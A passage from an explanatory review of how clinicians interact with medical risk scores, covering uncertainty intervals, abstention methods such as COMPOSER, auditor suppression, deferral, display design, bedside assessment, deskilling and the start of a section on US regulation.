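Only 22 of the 130 decision-support systems that Gray and colleagues reviewed expressed uncertainty beyond a simple probability, and some of those just reworded the probability. QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, gives the number of people in a crowd of 100 with the same risk factors who are likely to have a heart attack or stroke. This makes a 10% risk easier to picture, but doesn't show whether the patient's risk could just as well be 5% or 16%.

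An uncertainty interval around each risk score would show clinicians which patients need their judgement. Suppose a hospital treats patients for sepsis when their risk is 20% or higher, and one patient's score is 12%. An interval of 10% to 14% supports waiting, but an interval of 4% to 35% includes the threshold, so clinicians can't decide from the score alone whether to treat. Wide intervals would also have shown doctors that the heart-attack model built on 500 patients was unstable.

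Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed a display that also suggests what to do about the uncertainty, described in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024). They first interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used the Epic sepsis model, all of whom ignored it. One emergency physician said its alerts came three or four hours after staff had recognised the sepsis themselves. Only one of the six knew the software could show how much each factor contributed to the score. Several wanted help earlier in the process, such as with choosing which tests to order.

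The researchers' prototype, SepsisLab, draws the patient's risk of sepsis as a line that continues four hours into the future, with a grey band for the uncertainty. It also lists the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. A clinician can select one, such as lactate, and see an estimate of how its result would change the line and the band.

An invented example shows why this could help. A patient's lactate result is missing. In 60% of similar patients it is normal and the risk is 6%, and in the other 40% it is high and the risk is 21%. Without the test, the best estimate is 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 21% = 12%. A white blood cell count would move the estimate only to 10% or 14%. If the treatment threshold is 20%, only the lactate test could change the decision. SepsisLab ranks tests by how much they reduce uncertainty, which will often, but not always, put the test that could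 change the decision first. For example, a test that narrows the risk range from 60–90% to 70–80% reduces uncertainty, but the doctor would treat the patient either way.

Six clinicians reviewed the prototype and said they would like to use it in their daily work. Their review can't show whether using it would improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues chose the grey band partly because earlier research had found that people trust intervals, but they acknowledge that other displays have led to more accurate judgements of risk.

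### Withholding the score

A model abstains when it withholds its output for patients on whom it is likely to be unreliable. Conformal prediction is one way to choose those patients. It compares each new patient with a reference group from the data used to build the model.

Suppose the reference group has 99 patients. The software measures how unusual each of them and the new patient are, then counts how many reference patients are at least as unusual as the new one. If two are, the new patient's p-value is (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, where the 1 stands for the new patient. If the new patient came from the same population as the reference group, someone this unusual would turn up only about 3% of the time. With a 5% cutoff, the software withholds the risk score. If 30 reference patients were at least as unusual, the p-value would be 0.31 and the software would show the score.

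The 5% limits how often the software withholds a score from patients who belong to the reference population. It doesn't mean that 95% of the displayed scores are right.

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, used this method in COMPOSER, a sepsis model that runs every hour in three stages:

1. The model gives less weight to old measurements. The weight is 2/(1 + e^(*a*²*h*/24)), where *h* is the number of hours since the measurement and *a* is a value learned for each type of measurement. A fresh result has a weight of 1, and if *a* is 1, a day-old result has a weight of 0.54.
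2. The software compares the patient with two reference groups, one with sepsis and one without. If the p-value is 0.05 or less for both groups, it labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no score. (COMPOSER's formula leaves out the added 1, so two patients out of 99 would give 0.02.)
3. For everyone else, a neural network computes the risk of sepsis.

The first stage also helps keep scores from echoing clinicians' suspicions, because it lets the model account for out-of-date results without learning from how often staff ordered a test.

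COMPOSER withheld far more than 5% of its scores, probably because its developers had chosen the reference patients partly for their fairly complete data. In more than six million hourly checks, it withheld about 20% of scores for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. Across the six groups of patients in the study, a median of 1.1% of those with sepsis never received a score.

At a hospital that had not supplied training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. The comparison tested COMPOSER as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from withholding scores.

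### Wrong scores for ordinary-looking patients

A check for unusual patients can catch only errors that make a patient look unusual. If someone types a haemoglobin of 131 instead of 13.1, the record will look unlike any in the reference group. But if someone types 13.1 for a man whose haemoglobin is 9.1, his record looks normal and the software displays a score that is too low.

Bedside information causes the same difficulty. The confused patient with a sepsis score of 12% may have typical vital signs and blood results. If the model doesn't use confusion as an input, her confusion can't make her look unusual or widen the interval around her score. The screen might show a range of 10% to 14% when her risk is 29%. The pneumonia model could likewise have shown a narrow interval around the low risk it predicted for patients with asthma.

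These methods therefore help most with faulty data, missing data and patients unlike those in the training data. A nurse who overrides a score because of something the model leaves out has just as much reason to do so when the score's interval is narrow.

### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

In December 2022, two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER. If a patient's score was above the threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert and the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that she suspected no infection, that treatment was already under way, or that she would notify a physician immediately. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report that nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a physician immediately, and left only 5.9% unanswered.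 Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average, so there was little reason for alert fatigue.

The researchers compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died after the launch without the alert, a difference of 1.9 points. The extra 1.1 points come from a statistical model, which used the season, patient numbers and other factors to predict that the death rate would otherwise have risen.

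Other reasons for caution are that both departments started using the alert, so there was no comparison group from the same months, and that deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The departments also recorded about 7.9 patients with sepsis a day after the launch, compared with 7.2 before. Winter infections could explain the increase, but so could diagnosing milder cases, the problem that Dutta and colleagues raised about the Epic alert. Patients had similar organ-failure scores at diagnosis in both periods, though, which counts against the second explanation.

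Even if the alert did save lives, nobody can say how much abstention contributed. The hospitals had spent months preparing, trained their nurses and given them frequent feedback. More patients also received the full sepsis bundle after the launch (53.4%, against an expected 48.4%). No department used a version of COMPOSER that displayed every score, so the study could not isolate the effect of withholding some.

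### Suppressing predictions that are probably wrong

Another approach is to train a second model, called an auditor, to predict which of the first model's outputs are wrong or highly uncertain, and then hide those outputs. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested this on emergency-department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a hospital in Boston. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days.

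The records showed what clinicians had decided without the models, and the researchers simulated how they would have responded to a prediction. The simulated clinicians changed their decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had expected. They always did so for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and they did so 20% of the time for everyone else. The table gives the AUCs, with a range for the three versions of the auditor:

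| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Clinicians shown unsuppressed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

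Suppression removed most of the benefit of showing the model's predictions at triage, where the model was better than the clinicians. It prevented most or all of the harm from showing them at discharge, where the clinicians were better, but the Boston clinicians would have done better still with no model. Clinicians with suppressed predictions outperformed both the model and clinicians working alone only for discharges at Vanderbilt, and by less than 0.01.

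The clinicians' AUCs for return visits were surprisingly high, at above 0.9, perhaps because the outcome partly reflected their own decisions. The simulation also left out two important behaviours. Its clinicians never rejected a prediction because of something they had noticed about the patient, and low predictions never falsely reassured them.

Brown and colleagues also examined fairness by comparing error rates between groups defined by race, age and sex. They averaged the difference between two groups in the share of true cases identified and the difference in their false-alarm rates. If clinicians identify 80% of the true cases in one group and 70% in another, with false-alarm rates of 20% and 16%, the measure is (10 + 4)/2 = 7 percentage points. Zero means both groups have the same error rates.

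With the realistic models in the table, simulated decisions were often fairer with suppression than without it. Compared with clinicians working alone, suppression was at least as fair when the model was the better predictor. When the clinicians were better, they were fairer on their own or about equally fair. Suppression could still make care less fair if a model works badly for a minority group, because the auditor may hide most of its predictions for that group and only other patients would benefit from the software. This didn't happen in the simulations, but the results come from two tasks and simulated behaviour, and Brown and colleagues recommend further tests with systematically biased models.

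### How clinicians interpret a missing score

Clinicians may draw conclusions from a missing score, so withholding one is different from having no software at all. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions without AI, with all of its predictions, or with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition (false negatives), possibly because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

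The researchers used the confirmed diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, then added some mistakes to make the selection more realistic. A hospital has no confirmed diagnoses at the time of the decision, so its software might choose less well.

Patients without a COMPOSER score are at lower risk on average, because the model withheld 8% of scores for patients with sepsis and 20% for the rest. Suppose sepsis is developing in 400 of 10,000 hourly checks. The model would withhold 32 of those 400 scores and 1,920 of the other 9,600, so the risk among patients without a score would be 1.6% (32 of 1,952), compared with 4% overall. But this average combines patients who simply haven't had a blood test with patients whose illness is unlike anything in the training data, and a nurse shouldn't be equally reassured about both.

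Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how clinicians should treat indeterminate patients differently from those with low scores. They suggest separating the indeterminate cases by cause, so that the system would suggest ordering tests when a patient has too much missing data. In San Diego, the alert appeared only for scores above the threshold, so nurses apparently couldn't tell a withheld score from a low one.

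Clinicians who learn that the software hides its doubtful predictions may also check the remaining ones less carefully. Brown and colleagues warn that this could become dangerous as patients and treatments change. An outdated auditor would let more wrong predictions through to clinicians who had come to rely on it.

### Handing the decision to a clinician

With deferral, the software makes some decisions itself and passes the others to a clinician, who decides without it. It passes a patient to the clinician when its own expected loss is greater than the clinician's. Expected loss is the harm of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability, added together.

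Suppose missing a case does nine units of harm and an unnecessary treatment does one, so that the model treats from a risk of 10%. Working alone, clinicians treat 80% of the patients who have the condition and 30% of those who don't. For a patient with a score of 12%, the model would treat, and its expected loss is 0.88 × 1 = 0.88. The clinicians' expected loss is 0.12 × 0.2 × 9 + 0.88 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.48, so the software should defer. The same calculation for other scores gives:

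| Score | Model's decision | Model's expected loss | Clinicians' expected loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Don't treat | 0.09 | 0.32 | Model |
| 12% | Treat | 0.88 | 0.48 | Clinician |
| 60% | Treat | 0.40 | 1.20 | Model |

In this example the clinician gets the patients near the threshold, because clinicians are assumed to judge patients equally well at every score. If they did badly with borderline patients, the model should decide those cases too. The rule therefore requires an estimate of how well clinicians perform on each kind of patient and a measure of the model's uncertainty.

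CoDoC, a system that Google researchers published in 2023, learns such a rule for an existing diagnostic AI. It compares the AI's scores and clinicians' own readings with the confirmed results of past cases to learn at which scores the clinician is the better judge. The researchers tested it on past mammograms and chest X-rays. Tests on past cases can't show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the patients the software referred to them.

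Deferral is harder to apply to a risk score on a ward. The hospital needs records of what clinicians decide when they haven't seen the score, and it stops collecting these once everybody uses the score. The existing records become outdated as staff and treatments change. The hospital could hide the score for a random sample of patients, but some of them might have benefited from it. The deferral rule also uses an expected loss averaged across clinicians, so it may defer to a doctor who is much worse than average.

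A more basic problem is that the software chooses which patients to pass on using only its own inputs, before any clinician has given an opinion. It can learn that clinicians usually do better with a certain kind of patient, but it can't detect that a nurse has just noticed something about a particular patient. If the confused patient had a score of 1%, the software would make the decision itself and nobody would ask the nurse. Deferral seems better suited to tasks such as reading scans, where most of the evidence is in the image.

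### Combining both judgements by formula

A hospital could record both the clinician's judgement and the model's and combine them with a formula, instead of choosing between them. People often combine the two poorly. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of recent experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) devised a formula that uses the clinician's opinion only where it has proved informative. They tested it on the patients with gastrointestinal bleeding from their earlier study. ExpertTest had suggested that the doctors knew something beyond the nine Glasgow-Blatchford inputs, but it didn't show which patients this knowledge helped them assess. Grouping patients with identical inputs couldn't show this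 either, because the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people.

The researchers therefore formed larger groups of patients whom no model of a chosen type could usefully tell apart. With X for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome, a group S qualifies if

|Cov(*f*(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for every model *f* of that type, where α is a small number. Cov, the covariance, measures how closely the model's predictions and the outcomes rise and fall together. If it is near zero for every model, none of them gives noticeably higher scores to the members of the group who go on to have the event. The researchers then check whether the doctors' decisions do any better within the group.

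Two invented groups of 100 patients each have 20 adverse outcomes. In the first, doctors admit 60 patients, 19 of whom have an adverse outcome, and discharge 40, one of whom does. The formula would give a risk of 32% to patients the doctors want to admit and 2.5% to the others. In the second group, doctors admit 50 patients and discharge 50, and each half has ten adverse outcomes. The formula would give everyone in this group a risk of 20%, so the hospital could save the doctors' time.

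For models that sort patients with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row, seven groups were enough to cover all the bleeding patients. The doctors' decisions added information that no model of this type could supply. These decisions also predicted outcomes among patients with the same Glasgow-Blatchford score, including those just above and below the threshold of 2. A more complex model might have extracted some of this information from the nine inputs.

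Unlike deferral, this method can use what a clinician has noticed about the individual patient. But within a group, the formula gives every decision to admit the same weight, whether the doctor has found out that the patient takes a blood thinner or just feels uneasy. In effect, the method checks doctors' claimed exceptions, as Meehl advised, but only in aggregate.

In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues took a different approach, named after chess tournaments in which people and computers play on the same team. They built a model to predict readmission within 30 days, using data on 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants at the Mayo Clinic. It had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for medical experts who saw the same information in a survey. The experts focused most on a history of diabetes and average blood glucose, while the model relied mainly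 on how much the glucose varied. Seeing the model's prediction improved the experts' estimates, but they gave it too little weight and remained less accurate than the model alone.

The researchers then trained a second model to imitate the experts' estimates and used its output as an extra input to the first. This "centaur" raised the AUC by 2.42%, to about 0.86. The improvement is surprising because the experts' judgements were only slightly better than chance, the first model was already much more accurate, and the imitation uses the same patient data. Probably, 1,537 transplants are too few for an algorithm to find every useful pattern, and the experts' habits helped it find some that it had missed. With much more data, the advantage might disappear.

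The centaur also doesn't use the judgement of the doctor treating the patient. It estimates what experts would typically think given the recorded data, so it can't include what that doctor has learned at the bedside. A study by Arnold and colleagues, which Orfanoudaki and colleagues cite, comes closer to including this knowledge. It compared an early-warning model with physicians' judgements about which patients on general medical wards would deteriorate. Neither was significantly better, but the results suggested that a model combining both could rank patients more accurately.

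## Which displays and working routines lead to better overrides?

A hospital that buys a risk score usually can't change the model, but it can decide when staff see the score, how it is worded on screen and who has to respond. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly with X-rays, treatment advice or tasks outside medicine. Some designs make people agree with the software less often, which improves overrides only if people reject more of its wrong answers without rejecting many more of its right ones.

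### Recording a judgement first

Clinicians who have written down their own opinion can compare it with the software's output. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI system to look for abnormalities in X-rays. In one routine, the radiologists saw the AI's findings from the start. In the other, they recorded a provisional answer before seeing the findings and could then change it.

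Radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They did not become noticeably better at telling good advice from bad. When an AI is usually right, lowering agreement equally for its right and wrong answers loses more correct decisions than it gains. This is worthwhile only if the AI's errors are far more harmful than the radiologists' own.

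Radiologists who had committed to an answer were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is a drawback, since junior physicians in the intensive-care simulation often turned to senior colleagues when the advice was unsafe. However, recording a provisional answer did not lengthen the task, and it gives a hospital the separate judgements it needs for a paired-error audit.

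Asking clinicians for their own rating before showing them the score suits X-rays because a radiologist opens each image in order to judge it. A sepsis alert often arrives before the nurse has formed any view of the patient's risk. A hospital could ask for a quick rating at triage or at the start of a shift and show the score only afterwards, but it could not reasonably delay an urgent alert until somebody had filled in a form. The routine would therefore work best for scores that nobody needs within minutes, such as the risk of readmission.

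### Describing a risk or recommending an action

The same model output can appear as a description ("high risk of sepsis") or as an instruction ("start the sepsis bundle"). Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether the difference matters when the model is biased. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of crisis-hotline calls about men in a mental-health emergency, and asked them to decide whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers varied the men's race and religion.

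Without AI, race and religion made no difference to participants' decisions. When a biased model recommended what to do, clinicians and non-clinicians both made biased decisions. Their decisions remained unbiased when the same model only flagged a risk of violence and left them to choose what to do.

A descriptive flag leaves the clinician to decide what the risk calls for in this case. While deciding, people may notice that the facts of the call don't support sending the police. Alternatively, participants may have paid little attention to the flags. If so, descriptive wording would protect them from a bad model but also keep them from benefiting from a good one.

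Most risk scores start as descriptions of a patient's risk. A hospital makes them more like instructions, without changing the model, when it attaches a threshold, a protocol and a ready-made set of orders. Adam and colleagues' experiment is a reason to be careful with those additions, although it concerned police calls and measured bias rather than overall accuracy.

### Making people stop and think

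A more forceful approach prevents users from accepting advice immediately. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such designs cognitive forcing functions. The researchers tested three of them online with 199 members of the public, who chose replacement ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. One version asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another made people wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they asked.

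People who used these versions followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, so the people least inclined to question a suggestion gained least.

If a hospital ward imposed a 30-second wait on every alert, and 24 alerts were false for every true one, as in Tuttle and colleagues' hour-by-hour analysis, staff would spend twelve and a half minutes waiting for each true alert. They would probably look for ways round the delay. It makes more sense to reserve such measures for rare, serious decisions, such as withdrawing treatment after a high mortality score. Buçinca and colleagues did not test clinicians or risk scores.

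### Six difficult sepsis patients

These experiments suggest that doctors would make better decisions if software directed them less. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on sepsis treatment and found a different result.

The software recommends treatments rather than giving clinicians a risk score to judge. It finds the 100 most similar patients in an intensive-care database, groups them by the treatment they received and recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest death rate. The twelve possible treatments combine four ways of managing fluid (remove some with a diuretic, give none, give up to a litre or give more) with three choices of vasopressor (none, one or several).

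This method can make a sign of recovery look like a good treatment. One screen in the study recommended stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors. Doctors often do this when a patient is already improving, so the death rate may be low because of which patients they chose. The pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a low risk for a similar reason.

The researchers first compared the software with the decisions doctors made for 6,928 patients. Following the software would have been better overall, according to a statistical estimate that rewards survival and improving organ function. The advantage disappeared for patients who had abnormal results in several organ systems or for whom very different treatments looked plausible. Doctors most want help with such patients, so the experiment used only difficult cases.

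In late 2025, 228 US critical-care physicians completed the experiment online. More than 90% had worked in intensive care for at least five years. For each of four to six patients drawn from real records, they chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. One patient was a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia whose blood pressure had fallen to 80/45 despite a vasopressor, with a heart rate of only 48 beats per minute.

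Five specialists had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the software's advice. A choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats and withheld the advice for one randomly chosen patient, to see how physicians did without help.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
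|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | n/a |

Even experienced physicians found it hard to choose plans for these patients. Without advice, they chose an optimal plan less than half the time, and as a group they chose an average of 7.7 different plans per patient.

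Physicians who saw a single recommendation made optimal choices 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. This doesn't show that the advice helped, because physicians without advice made optimal choices 47.1% of the time. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the advantage over no advice was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077), and neither of the other formats differed significantly from no advice. The one clear difference between formats was that physicians made optimal choices more often with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid.

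The apparent size of the effect also depends on the measure. Before collecting data, the researchers planned to compare the full seven-point ratings, but they later switched to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. The planned analysis gave the same pattern of significant results but smaller differences. The odds of a higher-rated choice were 1.22 times as great with a single recommendation as with no advice (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.67), so a modest benefit and no benefit are both plausible.

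### How physicians improved on poor advice

To find out how physicians had avoided the software's mistakes, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. A neighbouring plan differs from the recommended one by a single step in either fluid or vasopressors. For example, if the software recommends no fluid and one vasopressor, a neighbouring plan is to give up to a litre of fluid with one vasopressor.

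Seeing a recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, so physicians showed some over-reliance. They distinguished better between good and poor recommendations when choosing neighbouring plans. The share choosing a neighbouring plan fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise alone was not significant, but the difference between the two changes was.

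The researchers use the term "advice adaptation" for cases in which a physician sees a surprising recommendation, reconsiders the patient and moves towards the recommendation without accepting all of it. For a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53, the recommendation made physicians 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan, in which they would start a vasopressor only if fluid did not work. The software could not have suggested such a plan, because none of its twelve treatments was conditional.

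Some of the physicians' comments support this account. Seven wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient or look at the case again, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me". Physicians who saw a single recommendation also reported second-guessing their plans more often than those who saw the other formats. The numbers are small, though, and people don't always know what changed their minds.

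How well adaptation worked also depended on the cases. The specialists' ratings alone determined which plan was optimal for each patient. Physicians who chose a plan one step from a poor recommendation did well because, for these patients, that was often the plan the specialists preferred. If the software had been several steps off, the same habit would have led physicians towards a wrong plan. Six patients are too few to show which situation is more common, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data.

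The less directive formats produced a different pattern. When the software listed options to consider, physicians chose one of the listed plans more often, whether the list was good or poor. For poor lists, the share rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. Some physicians found conflicting options confusing, and one wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Options to avoid also misled physicians. When the software warned against a plan that the specialists rated highly, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three physicians said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

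The sepsis result weakens the hotline experiment's case for less directive wording but doesn't contradict it. In the hotline experiment, Adam and colleagues removed the recommendation and left a description of the situation. Every format in the sepsis experiment named treatments, and two of the formats gave physicians more to read and compare. A short description of risk might still work better than a recommendation. On this evidence, hospitals should not complicate a display to make it less directive.

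Risk scores also give doctors less to adapt than treatment recommendations do. A doctor can amend a recommendation that is slightly wrong, but a sepsis score of 12% that should be 29% contains no plan to amend. Like a recommendation, a score might still prompt the doctor to look at the patient again, and a hospital can build that step into its response to an alert.

### Sending someone to the bedside

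A hospital can use a high score to prompt a bedside assessment instead of recommending treatment. The clinician then decides after examining the patient, with much more information than the score uses. A false alarm also does less harm. If a hospital treats sepsis once the risk reaches 20%, its threshold implies that treating a true case does four times as much good as treating a false one does harm. If an unnecessary bedside check does only a tenth as much harm as unnecessary treatment, and a check is just as good at getting true cases treated, the ratio becomes 40 to one. The hospital should then send somebody once the risk reaches about 2.4% (1/41), if it has the staff.

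Another reason to assess the patient first is that the standard treatment may not suit every patient. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute over giving every patient in septic shock 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Critics argue that some of these patients are not short of fluid, and that a large volume can harm those with weak hearts or lungs. If an alert starts the whole sepsis treatment bundle, a doctor has to override part of it for such a patient, whereas if it summons a nurse or doctor, they can choose the treatment after seeing the patient.

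In Sepsis Watch, a nurse reviews the model's output before anyone decides what to do. Nguyen and colleagues report that patients received antibiotics sooner with this review. They also describe a programme in five emergency departments that combined automatic monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations. The share of sepsis patients who received the full bundle rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. The increase shows that staff responded, but it is a poor measure of their judgement. A patient counts as a failure if any required step is missing, so a doctor who rightly withheld fluid could lower the figure.

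Hospitals have also used this approach for deterioration in general. The Epic Deterioration Index is a score in Epic's record system that estimates how likely a hospital patient is to get worse. At RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, the software automatically notified a rapid response team, the staff who come to deteriorating patients on ordinary wards, when a score passed the threshold. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues, which compared patients in 11 hospitals before and after the change. Fewer patients died in hospital afterwards, and the teams went into action more often.

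A before-and-after comparison can make improvements that would have happened anyway look like effects of a new system. Patients whose scores were just below the threshold, and who triggered no notification, provide a partial check. Their mortality did not change, but it should also have fallen if better care throughout the hospitals or a healthier mix of patients had caused the fall in deaths.

The check can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the people who responded to it. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the group standardised its response teams and made a full team available around the clock. Patients above the threshold would gain most from stronger teams, because the software sent the teams to them. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* also mentions staff education and alerts in the record, and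 credits "the partnership around the algorithm" for the lower mortality. A hospital that installed the same alert without staffing a team to respond to it could not expect the same result.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, an earlier study of the same index, used patients near the threshold more systematically. It covered four general medical units at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022, where an alert prompted nurses and physicians to respond together. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients who score just above a threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only patients above the threshold trigger an alert. If outcomes differ sharply at the threshold, the alert is probably the reason.

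According to the study's summary, the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points, among 9,938 patients, in the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. This estimate applies best to patients near the threshold and is less informative about those with very high scores. The combined outcome is also hard to interpret because it counts a rapid response call as a bad event, whereas the New Jersey hospitals used such calls as the remedy. If nurses and physicians on the four units handled more problems themselves, calls could have fallen without the patients being any less ill.

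A randomised trial described in NEJM Journal Watch tested a different early-warning system, which analyses notes and observations as nurses enter them. The trial assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Because the score is based on nursing records, it may partly pass on a nurse's concern to a physician who hasn't yet heard it.

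Hospitals that can't randomise can instead create a comparison group by computing alerts without sending them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York. Some units sent the alerts to nurses and physicians or to a rapid response team, while others generated alerts that nobody saw. The same rule identified patients in both groups, although the units could still have differed in other ways.

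These studies measured whether patients did better with a warning system, but they did not evaluate the decisions staff made at the bedside. A response team that examined and treated every flagged patient could lower mortality without overriding any alerts. To learn whether bedside assessment improves overrides, a hospital would have to record which flagged patients the team decided not to treat and what happened to them.

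### Practice with wrong scores

Few clinicians get to practise on known errors, and a malfunction in an otherwise reliable system may be the first they see. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested such practice outside medicine in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the software's rare failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told about them, although not always thoroughly enough.

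A hospital could adapt this by giving nurses past cases in which the score was misleading, such as a patient whose blood count was mistyped or one whose confusion was not included in the model's data. The hospital would also need to include plenty of cases with sound scores, or staff might learn only to distrust the software. The training should take place in simulations, because putting a false score in a real patient's record would be dangerous. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of training with a clinical risk score.

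Showing clinicians how their earlier decisions turned out might also help. Totals are more informative than single cases, because clinicians can learn little about a probability from one patient's outcome, and a report of one missed case could frighten a nurse into accepting every alert. Suppose a nurse answers 100 sepsis alerts, 12 of them true. She dismisses 60, including three true ones, and acts on 40, including nine true ones. Sepsis was therefore present in 5% of the cases she dismissed and 22.5% of those she acted on. Both figures would have been about 12% if she had chosen at random, so she is distinguishing true alerts from false ones better than chance. She can also review the three she missed for something they had in common.

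The nurses who used COMPOSER in San Diego received frequent feedback, but also training and a new alert at about the same time, so the effect of the feedback alone is unknown. The radiologists who misjudged the chest X-ray algorithm had seen 50 examples of its output beforehand, which suggests that exposure to a system is not enough to judge it accurately.

### Losing the skill to disagree

All of these routines depend on clinicians still being able to judge a patient without the software. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that regular use of AI erodes this skill. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the live video. The researchers examined only colonoscopies that doctors did without the software, in the three months before its introduction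 and the three months after.

Before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients whose procedures were done without AI. The doctors may have come to expect the software to point out polyps and searched less carefully when it was off. But the study was observational, and a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also have lowered the rate.

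The colonoscopy study did not test risk scores, which might erode skill more slowly because a nurse still has to examine and care for a patient whatever the score is. Or the loss might be harder to notice, because nurses seldom write down their own estimate of a patient's risk, whereas endoscopists routinely count the adenomas they find. A hospital could test the effect of a risk score by asking nurses to rate a sample of patients before it introduces the score, then asking them again a year later with the score hidden.

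## What do law and liability ask of a clinician who disagrees with a score?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union rely on clinicians to catch a score's mistakes. They require less of some developers, or require particular features, because they assume a trained person will review the output and can reject it. If a patient is then harmed, a court may have to decide whether that person should have followed the score or overridden it.

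### The American test

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions, set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
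2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
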